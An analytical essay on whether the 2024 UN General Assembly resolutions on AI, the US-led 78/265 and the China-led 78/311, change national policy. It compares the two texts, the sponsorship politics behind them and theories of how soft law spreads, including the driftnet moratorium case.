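# Do Nonbinding UN Resolutions on AI Change National Policy?

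## What a General Assembly resolution can and cannot do

All 193 member states of the United Nations sit in its General Assembly, and each has one vote. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on the civilian uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 21 March), and China led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311, 1 July). Both passed by consensus because no state asked for a vote, and neither is legally binding. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, still called the Chinese text "great and far-reaching" (Fortune, 2024), and American officials praised theirs just as highly. The question is whether texts like these change what governments, and the companies that develop advanced AI models, do.

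### From draft to adoption

A resolution is "essentially one long sentence" (United Nations, 2018) whose subject is "The General Assembly". An unnumbered preamble lists the reasons and earlier texts that the drafters want on record. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, in which the Assembly asks somebody to do something. Each opens with a verb, such as "Encourages", "Calls upon" or "Requests", and delegations bargain hard over the choice of verb.

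One government writes the first draft and becomes the main sponsor. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the Assembly's routines, the sponsor normally negotiates the best text it can get before formally submitting, or "tabling", it. Where delegations cannot agree on new wording, they fall back on "agreed language", meaning phrases from earlier resolutions. Near the end, the sponsor may set a deadline for objections from national capitals and treat silence as assent. American diplomats engaged with more than 120 countries over their AI resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China held four rounds of consultations on its own resolution, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

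The United Nations' *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals* let other states co-sponsor a draft until the moment of adoption, and many wait to do so. The American draft that the UN General Assembly circulated on 11 March listed 55 sponsors. Ten days later, just before the adoption, an official read out 68 more, including China, which brought the total to 123. More than half of the sponsors therefore joined after the draft had circulated. Some of them had probably helped to negotiate it, but co-sponsoring at that stage requires very little of a government, and the published resolution does not list the sponsors.

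The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. According to the verbatim record, the President asked, "May I take it that the Assembly decides to adopt" the draft, and nobody objected. The Assembly adopted the next item, a proposal to make 2025 the International Year of Peace and Trust, in the same way.

The consensus on both AI texts is weaker evidence of support than Fortune's phrase "widespread global support" suggests. According to the Swiss handbook, the Assembly presumes that every draft will pass without a vote unless a state requests one. Consensus therefore means only that no state requested a vote, which is weaker than unanimity, and it can cover disagreement about what the words mean. When the US ambassador introduced 78/265, she told the Assembly that her government understood technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer. Poorer countries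 that hope to receive the technology may not share that reading. Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position after the adoption, but the President ruled that the request had come too late, and the meeting record does not contain Mexico's view.

### Legal force

Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945, lets the General Assembly address a wide range of subjects but gives it very little power over them. Under Article 10 it may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and "make recommendations" to member states. Article 11 lets it make recommendations on peace and security, Article 13 has it start studies and make recommendations on cooperation in fields from economics to health, and Article 14 lets it recommend ways to peacefully settle situations that threaten friendly relations among nations. Under Article 12 it may not make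 recommendations about a dispute that the Security Council is handling, unless the Council asks.

The Assembly can make decisions about the UN's internal affairs. Article 17 gives it control of the budget and each member's contribution, and Article 22 lets it create new bodies. It used this kind of power in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reported. The Chinese-led resolution has one paragraph of this sort, which requests that the Secretary-General, the head of the UN's staff, report "within existing resources" on the difficulties that developing countries face. The Swiss handbook explains that drafters use such phrases to avoid triggering a claim on the budget.

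Governments are not obliged to follow the Assembly's recommendations. Each state is responsible for carrying them out, and the Assembly has no inspectors to send and no money to withhold. It has even less influence over AI companies, which are not members of the UN. In resolution 78/265, the Assembly "encourages" states to develop rules for AI but only "invites" the private sector to join in.

A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join it. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted a treaty on AI two months after resolution 78/265, and states that join it must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A law-journal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), describes that treaty as the first binding international agreement regulating AI. According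 to the note, the General Assembly resolution contains goals and principles but no rules, and starts no negotiation towards a binding instrument.

The Security Council has fifteen members, but under Article 25 of the Charter all 193 UN member states agree to carry out its decisions. Only the Council can take enforcement action against a state (Ramsden 2021, *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability*). It has imposed no obligations concerning the subjects of the two AI resolutions.

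Some lawyers give recommendations more weight than this. According to Ramsden, the jurist Blaine Sloan argued that even a recommendation has mandatory elements and can become binding through practice. Others hold that states must at least consider a recommendation in good faith. Ramsden is more cautious and treats a resolution as evidence of international law, never as a source of it. The evidence is strongest when the Assembly words a text as a rule and a large majority supports it as a rule. By that test, the AI resolutions are poor evidence of any legal duty. They had wide support, but in the main appeal for safe AI systems in resolution 78/265, the Assembly encouraged states to act "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities and circumstances".

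### Soft law

Lawyers use the term soft law for written international standards that states agree to without being legally bound. Several such standards on AI already existed before the two resolutions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued AI principles in 2019, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and 28 states and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

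Governments have practical reasons to like soft law. Ramsden quotes an American delegate who complained in 1962, during talks on rules for outer space, that treaties take a long time to prepare and ratify, while a draft resolution could go to the Assembly at once. The next year, a Soviet delegate said that resolutions let states reach unanimity and keep their flexibility, and that full legal form could come later.

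Binding law sometimes follows a resolution. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began in 1948 as a standard to aim at, and states later copied much of it into binding treaties. In 1952 the Assembly treated apartheid as inconsistent with the "higher interests of humanity", and by 1966 it was calling apartheid a crime against humanity. Work on other subjects stalls. The Assembly's study of universal jurisdiction, the principle that any country's courts may try certain grave crimes, was in its thirteenth session when Ramsden wrote. Even a treaty would not settle whether national policy changes, because a government can sign one without changing anything at home, or make major changes without one.

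### What would count as a change in national policy

A policy change can be a new law or strategy, a different clause in a law that was already coming, new spending, a new agency, or a new vote or diplomatic position. The size of a change doesn't show what caused it. A new AI agency is a big change, but it is no evidence of UN influence if parliament approved its funding a year before the resolution. The table therefore runs from weak to strong evidence of influence.

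| What an observer finds | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| A minister or a national strategy cites the resolution | Officials knew of the text. A citation costs nothing and may be a courtesy. |
| A new law, strategy or agency on the same subject appears after the resolution | The order of events fits. So it would if the plans were older. |
| A clause changes between two national drafts, and the new wording matches the resolution | Officials used the text. The policy itself might have come anyway. |
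| A government commits money or staff, and its budget papers give the resolution as a reason | This is costly, so harder to dismiss. Officials may still be citing the UN to justify spending they wanted. |
| A government reverses a vote, a diplomatic position or a plan, and records show that the resolution moved it | The state did something it would not otherwise have done. |

A national policy that shares wording with a resolution may have taken it from another source. American officials took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in 78/265 from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, so a country that uses it may have got it from Washington. More distinctive wording would be better evidence, such as the eleven-stage life cycle of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", that both resolutions contain. Even then, a researcher would have to check that no earlier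 document had the same list.

### Why cause is hard to show

The bottom row of the table depends on what the state would have done had the Assembly never adopted the resolution, which nobody can observe. Ramsden surveyed the Assembly's recommendations on atrocity crimes and found that cause is often difficult to establish even when a state acts after the Assembly has asked it to.

A resolution can appear to have influenced national policy when states endorse only what they already meant to do, which is a selection effect. The United States is the clearest example. The executive order of October 2023 instructed American officials to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI, and five months later they brought Resolution 78/265 to the Assembly. American safety rules that agree with the resolution are therefore not evidence that it worked, because American policy shaped the resolution.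 China had also announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The resolution's hedged wording makes the selection effect worse, because a state that acts in line with its existing priorities is already doing what the resolution recommends.

A common trend can also produce both the resolution and the laws. Generative AI alarmed and excited governments in 2023 and 2024, and they acted nationally, regionally and at the UN at the same time. China issued rules for generative AI in July 2023. The European Union gave its AI Act final approval in May 2024, and the African Union was consulting on a continental strategy that spring. The AI Act became law after resolution 78/265, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, so counting every later law as an effect of the resolution would wrongly include it.

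Comparing the number of laws adopted before and after a resolution can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 countries adopt an AI law in the two years before a resolution and 36 do so in the two years after it, a rise of 80 percent. If the figures for the two earlier two-year periods were 5 and 10, the number had been doubling each time, and about 40 countries would have been expected to adopt a law without the resolution. The resolution then seems to have had no effect, or even to have slowed adoption. But perhaps the countries keenest to legislate had already done so, and without the resolution the figure would have dropped to 28. In that case the resolution added eight laws. The count of 36 is consistent with all of these explanations. Suppose also that 25 of the 36 governments had begun drafting before the resolution. That leaves 11 laws that are serious candidates for owing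 their existence to it, though the other 25 are worth checking for clauses that changed after it.

It is hard to tell whether a General Assembly resolution changed national policy, because the Assembly addresses the same text to all its members at once, leaving no comparison group of countries that did not receive it. One could compare the 123 sponsors of resolution 78/265 with the 70 states that did not sponsor it, including Russia and Mexico, but the sponsors chose themselves, and governments already keen on AI rules may have been more likely to sign. Researchers can use weaker methods, such as searching drafts, budgets and minutes for the moment when a plan changed, or studying fields in which countries adopted a standard at different times and using the late adopters as the comparison group. Counting AI laws before and after 2024 might, at best, rule out a very large effect.

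## The US-led and China-led resolutions compared

Tracing the effects of the two resolutions on national laws and budgets requires knowing what the General Assembly asked for. Most of the detail in the US-led resolution 78/265 concerns how governments should regulate and check AI systems, while nearly all of the detail in the China-led resolution 78/311 concerns help for poorer countries.

### The March text

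In paragraph 3 of resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly encourages governments to develop "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks" for AI, and invites companies, universities and civil society groups to join in. A statute, a voluntary code or a strategy paper would each satisfy this request, so almost any government that was doing something about AI in 2024 was already doing what paragraph 3 encourages.

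Paragraph 5 is the only place in either resolution where the Assembly asks anyone to stop using an AI system. It calls on states and, "where applicable", others to "refrain from or cease" using any system that creates "undue risks" to people's human rights, or that is "impossible" to run without breaking international human rights law. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, commended this wording in its statement *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development* and noted that civil society groups had found it "an uphill battle" to get such messages across.

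Paragraph 5 would be hard to hold a government to, though. The Assembly named no forbidden system, whereas the European Union's AI Act bans particular uses, including social scoring and predictive policing, as the law-journal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) points out. "Impossible" is also a hard standard to meet. A police force may misuse face recognition every day, but it could in principle operate the same software lawfully, so only the "undue risks" test could rule it out, and the Assembly did not define "undue".

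Paragraph 6 comes closest to a regulator's checklist. In it, the UN General Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI through 17 lettered items. Item (b) covers finding, testing and reducing risks before a system is used, and item (c) covers ways for users and outsiders to report flaws, misuse and incidents afterwards. Under item (g), developers would watermark or label AI-generated content "where technically feasible and appropriate", so that people can tell where it came from. Item (k) covers human oversight, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision. Items (e) and (l) cover impact assessments, which study the harm a system might do. The remaining items cover topics including copyright, personal data, bias in datasets, training data in many languages, and jobs.

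The phrase "internationally interoperable" appears five times in 78/265 and never in 78/311. Rules or tests are interoperable when a company that has met one country's requirements does not have to start again in another. This benefits any country whose companies sell AI abroad, and the United States had more such companies than any other country. In paragraph 7, which serves the same interest, the Assembly urges states to cooperate on "trusted cross-border data flows", meaning that personal and commercial data can move between countries under safeguards both sides accept. AI companies gather data and serve customers in many countries, so restrictions on moving data cost them money.

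The American-led resolution also has a lot about development, which is easy to miss from the press coverage of "safe" AI alone. In paragraph 4 the Assembly calls on states to help developing countries with digital infrastructure, research money, technical assistance and "technology transfer on mutually agreed terms". These provisions cover most of what China asked for three months later.

### The July text

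Paragraph 2 of Resolution 78/311 encourages states to build AI into their national development plans and to "make necessary investments". Paragraph 11 encourages developing countries to use the UN's help in preparing national AI strategies. These are probably the easiest requests in either resolution to check, since anyone can see whether a development plan covers AI, and a strategy usually names the organisations that helped to write it.

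In paragraph 5, the Assembly encourages developed countries and "developing countries in a position to do so" to transfer technology on mutually agreed terms, train people, run joint research laboratories and open centres for capacity-building, the UN's term for help with skills, infrastructure, funding and institutions. The quoted phrase lets China act as a donor while keeping its status as a developing country. The paragraph sets no amounts, so a government could cite a single seminar as its contribution.

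In paragraph 6 of the China-led resolution, the General Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days before the resolution was adopted, the US Treasury proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. On the day of adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, echoed paragraph 6 when he told reporters that such actions do not foster an inclusive business environment (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). China Daily quoted him as saying, "We urge the US to lift these sanctions."

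However, almost the same sentence appears in paragraph 9 of the earlier American-led resolution, where the Assembly "recognizes the need for increased collaboration" to provide such an environment. The July version uses a stronger verb, "Calls upon", and gives the sentence its own paragraph.

In paragraph 7 of the China-led resolution, the Assembly only encourages states to "consider the benefits and risks" of spreading open-source AI, meaning systems that developers release for others to download, use and modify. In paragraph 12 it supports the UN's "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation". Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but paragraph 12 does not mention AI. The Assembly gives the UN more credit on that subject in the US-led resolution, where it acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to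 reaching global consensus" on safe AI.

Under paragraph 15, the Secretary-General is to report on developing countries' difficulties during the Assembly session that begins in September 2025. This is the only request in either resolution with both a named official and a date.

The table sets the two resolutions side by side, with the numbers of the operative paragraphs in brackets.

| Subject | 78/265 (March, US-led) | 78/311 (July, China-led) |
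|---|---|---|
| National policy | Develop rules and other frameworks for AI (3, 6a) | Put AI into development plans and invest in it (2) |
| Human rights | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law (5) | Respect human rights (2, 3) |
| Checks on AI systems | Test before use, report incidents, label AI content, keep human oversight, assess impact (6) | Nothing |
| Personal data | Protect it throughout a system's life (6e, 6j) | Nothing |
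| Data crossing borders | Promote trusted flows (7) | Nothing |
| Bias | Analyse and reduce bias in datasets (6h) | Take "proactive measures" against racism and algorithmic bias (7) |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms (4) | On mutually agreed terms, with training, laboratories and centres (5) |
| Business environment | A need to collaborate on a non-discriminatory one (9) | A call to provide one (6) |
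| Open-source AI | Study its part in closing digital divides (6o) | Weigh benefits and risks when spreading it (7) |
| UN bodies | Assess and improve their own response (10) | Give tailored help (9); Secretary-General to report (15) |
| Military AI | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution |

### Common ground

The operative parts of both resolutions open with the same promise, to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides", meaning the gaps between people or countries that have access to a technology and those that do not. Both also invoke the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and include the statement that human rights "must be respected". Only the US-led resolution, 78/265, contains a request to give up a system on human rights grounds.

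A senior American official, quoted in FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*, called the exclusion of military AI "a purposeful choice in pursuing a consensus-based UN resolution". The United States was then gathering signatures for a separate declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had backed by the time the law-journal note appeared. Fu told reporters that the military side of AI was very important and that China broadly supported plans for a resolution on it. So both governments kept the most divisive subject out of these two resolutions while pursuing it elsewhere.

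Much of the wording the two resolutions share comes from the March text, 78/265. The July text, 78/311, reaffirms 78/265 in its preamble and copies most of its definition of good AI systems, including the eleven stages of the life cycle. Both definitions describe systems that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and respectful of human rights and international law. The July text omits the rest of the March list, "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible".

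The China-led resolution, 78/311, drops the phrase "privacy preserving" found in the US-led text. It does not contain the word "privacy" anywhere, and its preamble leaves out the Assembly's resolution on the right to privacy in the digital age, which the US-led text cites. These omissions are consistent with a preference for avoiding the subject, but they do not prove one. The same cut removed "sustainable development oriented", to which China can have had no objection, so the drafters may simply have shortened the sentence.

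### What each text leaves out

Testing before use, incident reports, labels, oversight and impact assessment are all missing from 78/311, and this is its largest omission. China does regulate AI at home. Its 2023 measures on generative AI bind the companies that offer it and prohibit, among other things, content that incites "subversion of state power". But China did not use the Assembly to discuss how a government should police AI inside its own borders. The Global Times quoted Zhu Rongsheng, a security expert at Tsinghua University, as saying that the resolution matched the core principles of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023. A government that acts on 78/311 will end up with more AI, and perhaps more Chinese AI, but not necessarily any new rules.

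Resolution 78/265 has no equivalent to the statements in 78/311 that countries "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing and developing AI and that poverty is the greatest global challenge. It mentions computing power as something developing countries should be able to "harness", but does not specify who should provide it. In 78/311, the Assembly also notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, which is close to the wording it normally uses against unilateral economic sanctions. Yet neither resolution mentions chips or export controls, which were the main dispute over AI between the two governments.

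These gaps partly fit the picture of an American government that wanted domestic safeguards and compatible rules, and a Chinese one that wanted access, development and fewer restrictions on technology. But 78/311 reaffirms the earlier resolution and is about capacity-building, so there was less need to repeat the safeguards. The American-led text also has seven items on aid, which suggests that the US government was not interested only in regulation.

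Neither resolution contains the word "surveillance", and neither has a budget, a target or a way of checking whether states acted on it. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI poses "existential, universal challenges", but her examples were deepfakes, bias and lost jobs, and the US-led resolution makes no request about losing control of highly capable systems. Its only mention of "advanced artificial intelligence systems" comes at the end of an item on sharing information.

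### How China talks about AI at the UN

One resolution is weak evidence of what a government wants, because other states help write it. A government's own speeches avoid that problem. For *Framing AI at the UN*, a study from the University of Lodz in Poland, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) collected 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave in 2024 and 2025, all from the website of China's UN mission. Working from the Chinese originals, they tagged passages with seven themes (development, society, security, governance, economy, AI, and "hegemony and the West") and counted how often the AI tag fell on the same passage as another tag.

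They found 412 such pairings. Development accounted for 165 (40 percent), governance for 121 (29.4 percent) and security for 54 (13.1 percent). Society and the economy made up most of the rest. Hegemony and the West appeared only seven times (1.7 percent), or eight when the researchers included mentions of the United States. Chinese diplomats did criticise "small circles" and decoupling in speeches about AI, but seldom named the country they had in mind.

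Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject. Leaving aside the AI tag, development made up 34 percent of all the tagged passages, so its share rises only a little, to 40 percent, when the subject is AI. Governance made up about 8 percent, and its share nearly quadruples. Security falls from about 24 percent to 13. These comparisons are rough because they use two kinds of count, but they suggest that Chinese speeches on AI differ from other Chinese speeches more in their attention to who should make the rules than in their attention to development.

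| Theme | Share of all non-AI tags | Share of pairings with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Society | 23.9% | 8.7% |
| Security | 23.7% | 13.1% |
| Governance | 7.9% | 29.4% |
| Economy | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China uses vague principles on purpose, so that many countries can agree with it and nobody can hold it to much. The subjects they find missing from Chinese speeches, including data governance, surveillance and enforcement, match the omissions in 78/311 fairly well. But they studied what diplomats said in public, not the drafting process, so their evidence doesn't show that the vagueness is deliberate. They also had no American speeches for comparison. Resolution 78/265 has no enforcement mechanism either, and almost any text needs vague wording to get through the Assembly without a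 vote.

### Where "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from

Both resolutions use the slogan "safe, secure and trustworthy", which began as American domestic policy. In July 2023, seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. President Biden put the whole phrase in the title of his executive order of 30 October. On the same day, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) large, rich democracies welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The code came out of talks chaired by Japan, known as the Hiroshima process, and its stated aim is to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide".

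The Assembly adopted the phrase in March 2024, and the Chinese-led resolution repeated it in July, about a year after it appeared in a White House deal with seven companies.

The US-led resolution, 78/265, took more than the slogan from the G7. Its item 6(g) repeats the G7 code's phrase "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms" and also gives watermarking as an example. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), Thomas-Greenfield openly told delegates that the draft built on the Hiroshima process, the Bletchley Declaration and the principles of the OECD and the Group of 20, which is larger than the G7 and includes China.

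This shows that wording can spread quickly from a few governments to nearly all of them, and that a rival power will sign up to it. But it also means that a later national rule on watermarking that resembles item 6(g) may have taken its wording from the G7 code, with no influence from the Assembly.

### Winning sponsors

Thomas-Greenfield had been working since December 2023 to secure China's support, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A senior American official told reporters after the talks that they had taken more than 40 hours and included "lots of heated conversations" with Russia and China, and that the United States had accepted most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested. Russia and Cuba still did not co-sponsor the resolution. China was not among the 55 first sponsors on 11 March but joined later, "at the last minute" according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed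 Resolution on AI* (2024).

The published draft does not show who proposed which phrases. Some would have suited China, such as the references to a non-discriminatory business environment and to states' "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". The exclusion of military systems removed another obstacle. China also planned to bring its own resolution, and may have expected that supporting the American one would make it easier to get American support in return. The wording of 78/265 did not change between 11 March and the adoption, so any concessions China won were already in the text before it signed.

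Developing countries also influenced the text. Axios reported that they had asked for recognition of the threat to jobs and of the need for basic infrastructure such as electricity and broadband. Item 6(q) addresses jobs: states are to study AI's effects on labour markets and support workers who lose out. The resolution does not use the words "electricity" or "broadband". It refers instead to "digital infrastructure connectivity" and, more generally, to "major structural impediments", which a government could address without building any power lines. An American official told Defense One (2024) that the text also reflected the views of civil society and the private sector. About 97 countries had agreed to co-sponsor the resolution by the eve of adoption, and 123 eventually did.

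China's resolution gained sponsors faster than the US-led one. The draft that the UN General Assembly circulated on 25 June had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela but no member of the G7 or the European Union. Six days later it had more than 140, including the United States, according to Razdan in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. The wording did not change during those six days, so the bargaining was already over and only the gathering of sponsors remained.

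American officials had several reasons to sign. Nate Evans, the spokesman for the US mission, said that the negotiations had kept the Chinese text in line with the approach the United States set out in March. His description fits the text, which reaffirms 78/265, repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" and limits technology transfer to "mutually agreed terms", which Washington read as voluntary. The word "voluntary" does not occur in 78/265 but occurs three times in 78/311, applied to aid initiatives, joint laboratories and cooperation frameworks. With this wording, the resolution required nothing of Washington, and opposing it would have meant opposing help for poor countries that the United States had endorsed that spring.

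### Were the two texts rivals?

Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution the latest round in a "tug of war" with Washington, and treated it as more important for that contest than for its contents. Fu Cong said that the two resolutions were complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. Fu's description fits the texts better, because a government could do everything in both resolutions without contradiction. For example, it could test AI systems before use, label AI-generated content, put AI into its development plan and send officials on a training course in Shanghai.

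The lists of sponsors give more support to the idea of a contest. Of the 28 initial sponsors of China's draft, only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were also among the 55 initial sponsors of the American one. Nine more, including China, had joined the American list by the day of adoption. The other 15, among them Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, never did. So each government started with a mostly different group of sponsors and then recruited well beyond it.

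The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions, but this does not settle the matter, because co-sponsoring required little of them and refusing would have looked bad. It does show that neither saw the other's resolution as a threat to anything it was doing. They competed over who would be seen to lead and over how the agreed phrases would be interpreted afterwards, as Fu's remarks about the Treasury rule showed within hours. A state that wanted to please both governments could co-sponsor both texts, and at least 13 of China's first 28 sponsors did so.

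## How a nonbinding text could change national policy, in theory and in survey experiments

The two AI resolutions come with no money, inspectors or penalties, so they can change national policy only if somebody chooses to use them, such as a minister, a campaigner, the drafters of a later treaty, or a powerful government with its own ways of applying pressure. Some scholars have explained how each of them could use a resolution, and others doubt that this happens much. Researchers have also run survey experiments, but these test only whether people like a policy more once they learn that the UN supports it.

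### Persuasion

The best-known account of how standards spread between states is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. It describes a "norm life cycle" with three stages. First, campaigners and committed officials try to persuade governments to accept a new standard of behaviour, often through an international organisation. Progress is slow, and the governments that accept it usually have domestic reasons for doing so. Once about a third of the world's states have accepted the standard, many others tend to follow in a "cascade", even without much domestic demand, because they want other governments to think them respectable. In the last stage, officials and professionals apply the standard out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

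The campaign against landmines fits this pattern. About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. But Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others, because a ban on mines achieves little if the countries that make them don't join.

If an Assembly resolution works by persuasion, the number of countries with a matching policy should rise slowly and then fast, and late adopters should talk more about their international standing than about problems at home. Nearly two-thirds of the members sponsored resolution 78/265, so by the one-third rule it would already have been past the tipping point when the Assembly adopted it, if sponsoring counted as accepting the standard. But sponsoring is a much smaller step. The cascade may also have started earlier, because the OECD had published its AI principles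 five years before, and the Assembly may only have recorded an agreement that other bodies had already built.

### Learning, imitation and competition

In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett sorted the ways policies spread between countries into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Aydin (2015), reviewing two books on the subject, gives examples. The United States and the European Union used a mild form of coercion, threats and rewards, to spread rules against money laundering. Countries sign investment treaties partly because they compete for foreign companies. A government learns when it changes its mind about what works after seeing results elsewhere. It emulates when it copies a policy because respectable countries have it, without weighing the costs and benefits.

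Neither AI resolution contains evidence about which AI rules work, so officials could learn from them only indirectly, for example on the training courses that the Assembly encourages in 78/311. Emulation requires only the text, and would probably produce laws that copy its wording but have few staff to carry them out. Aydin points out that researchers struggle to tell learning from emulation, because they would have to know what officials believed beforehand. Competition could lead a government to adopt AI rules to reassure foreign customers, or to avoid them in order to attract AI companies.

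One of the books Aydin reviewed, by Fabrizio de Francesco, followed a policy past its adoption. It studied how rich countries took up regulatory impact analysis, the practice of estimating a rule's costs and benefits before making it. The OECD promoted the practice but could not compel anyone to use it. De Francesco found that the longer a country had taken part in the OECD's and the EU's networks of officials, the more likely it was to adopt the practice. The OECD's reviews of individual countries made no difference to adoption. The OECD had only a marginal influence on how well governments carried out the policy, and only a third of the adopters set up a way to evaluate the results. Late adopters did well mainly on the legal side, which suggests that many of them adopted the policy for show.

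An organisation without power can spread a policy, but perhaps only on paper. Repeated meetings among officials also seem to matter more than monitoring, and a General Assembly resolution by itself provides neither.

### Campaigners at home

The UN cannot punish a government for ignoring a nonbinding resolution, but the government's own citizens can pressure it. Chilton's *International Law and Support for Women's Rights* gives the example of a group that tells its government a policy is unfair to women. The group's argument is stronger if it can add that the government signed a treaty promising to change the policy. Scholars call this a domestic compliance mechanism. A resolution gives the group a weaker argument, because the group can say only that the government co-sponsored the text or that its ambassador did not object.

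In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that human rights treaties made the most difference in partly democratic countries. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights, and people in harsh dictatorships could not campaign for them. If the AI resolutions work through campaigners, we would expect briefings, parliamentary questions and court filings in partly democratic countries to quote these texts before policy changes. The most useful passage for campaigners is paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265, on giving up AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Resolution 78/311 gives them much less to use against their own government, although diplomats from poor countries could use it against rich ones.

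### From soft law to a treaty

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treat the hardness of law as a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly a text obliges states, how precise it is, and whether states have given a court or other body the power to interpret and apply it. They argue that governments often choose soft law partly for its speed, but also because they give up less independence and can learn about a new problem before making firm commitments. Some soft texts are a step towards a treaty, while others are as much of a commitment as states want to make.

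Outer space is an example of the first kind. The Assembly adopted a declaration of principles in December 1963, and governments put most of them into the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967. The same signs on AI would be later texts that are more precise on the same points, an agreement among governments to negotiate, and a body given the job of interpreting the result. The two AI resolutions are soft in all three of Abbott and Snidal's senses, but a lack of hardening by 2026 would not prove much, because the space treaty took three years even though both superpowers wanted it.

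### A powerful state behind the text

Sometimes one government can make others comply with a nonbinding text. The classic case is driftnet fishing. Driftnets hang in the open ocean like curtains, and the largest were tens of kilometres long. Ships from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used them to catch squid and tuna in the North Pacific, and also killed large numbers of dolphins, turtles and seabirds.

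In December 1989 the General Assembly recommended a moratorium on driftnet fishing from mid-1992, except in regions where conservation measures were enough to prevent unacceptable damage. In resolution 46/215, adopted without a vote on 20 December 1991, it dropped the exception and called on states to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and stop it on the high seas by 31 December 1992.

The United States could threaten trade sanctions under its own law. Since 1971 an amendment to the Fishermen's Protective Act had let the president restrict fish imports from countries that undermined international conservation programmes. In November 1992, about eight weeks before the deadline, Congress went further and passed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act. The act declared that American policy was to implement resolution 46/215, closed US ports to driftnet ships and provided for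 a ban on fish imports from countries that would not stop their vessels. The three Asian fleets stopped driftnet fishing around the deadline, although some ships elsewhere, notably Italian ones in the Mediterranean, continued for years.

The resolution was only part of the reason for this. Japan promised in November 1991 to stop, a month before the Assembly adopted the resolution, and by then American sanctions were already a serious possibility. Taiwan, which had no UN seat and was not part of the consensus, also stopped. In 1990, Congress had made ending high-seas driftnet fishing a goal of American policy. The resolution gave American officials a deadline and let them claim to be enforcing the world's decision, not just their own. That claim was useful because in 1991 an international trade panel had ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna that rested on US law alone.

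Driftnets were also easier to police than AI. An inspector needs to know only how long the net is and where the ship is. A similar trade law for AI would need an equally simple test, which the resolutions do not provide. If a powerful state did back either text, the countries that sell most to it or depend most on its aid would probably change their policies first. The effect would probably fade if that state lost interest.

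### Promises that cost nothing

Louis Henkin famously remarked that almost all nations meet almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk doubt that this means much without a way to count the breaches.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raise a different objection. They judge an agreement by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that governments mostly sign shallow agreements and keep them because doing so takes little effort, much as a village with a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour will have hardly any speeding. In a deep agreement each state has something to gain by cheating, so the agreement needs penalties, and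 a deeper agreement needs stronger ones. Dothan and colleagues also cite Oona Hathaway's argument that some states accept obligations they do not intend to fulfil because accepting them is good for their reputation. If so, those states get the benefit when the text is adopted, whether or not they later comply.

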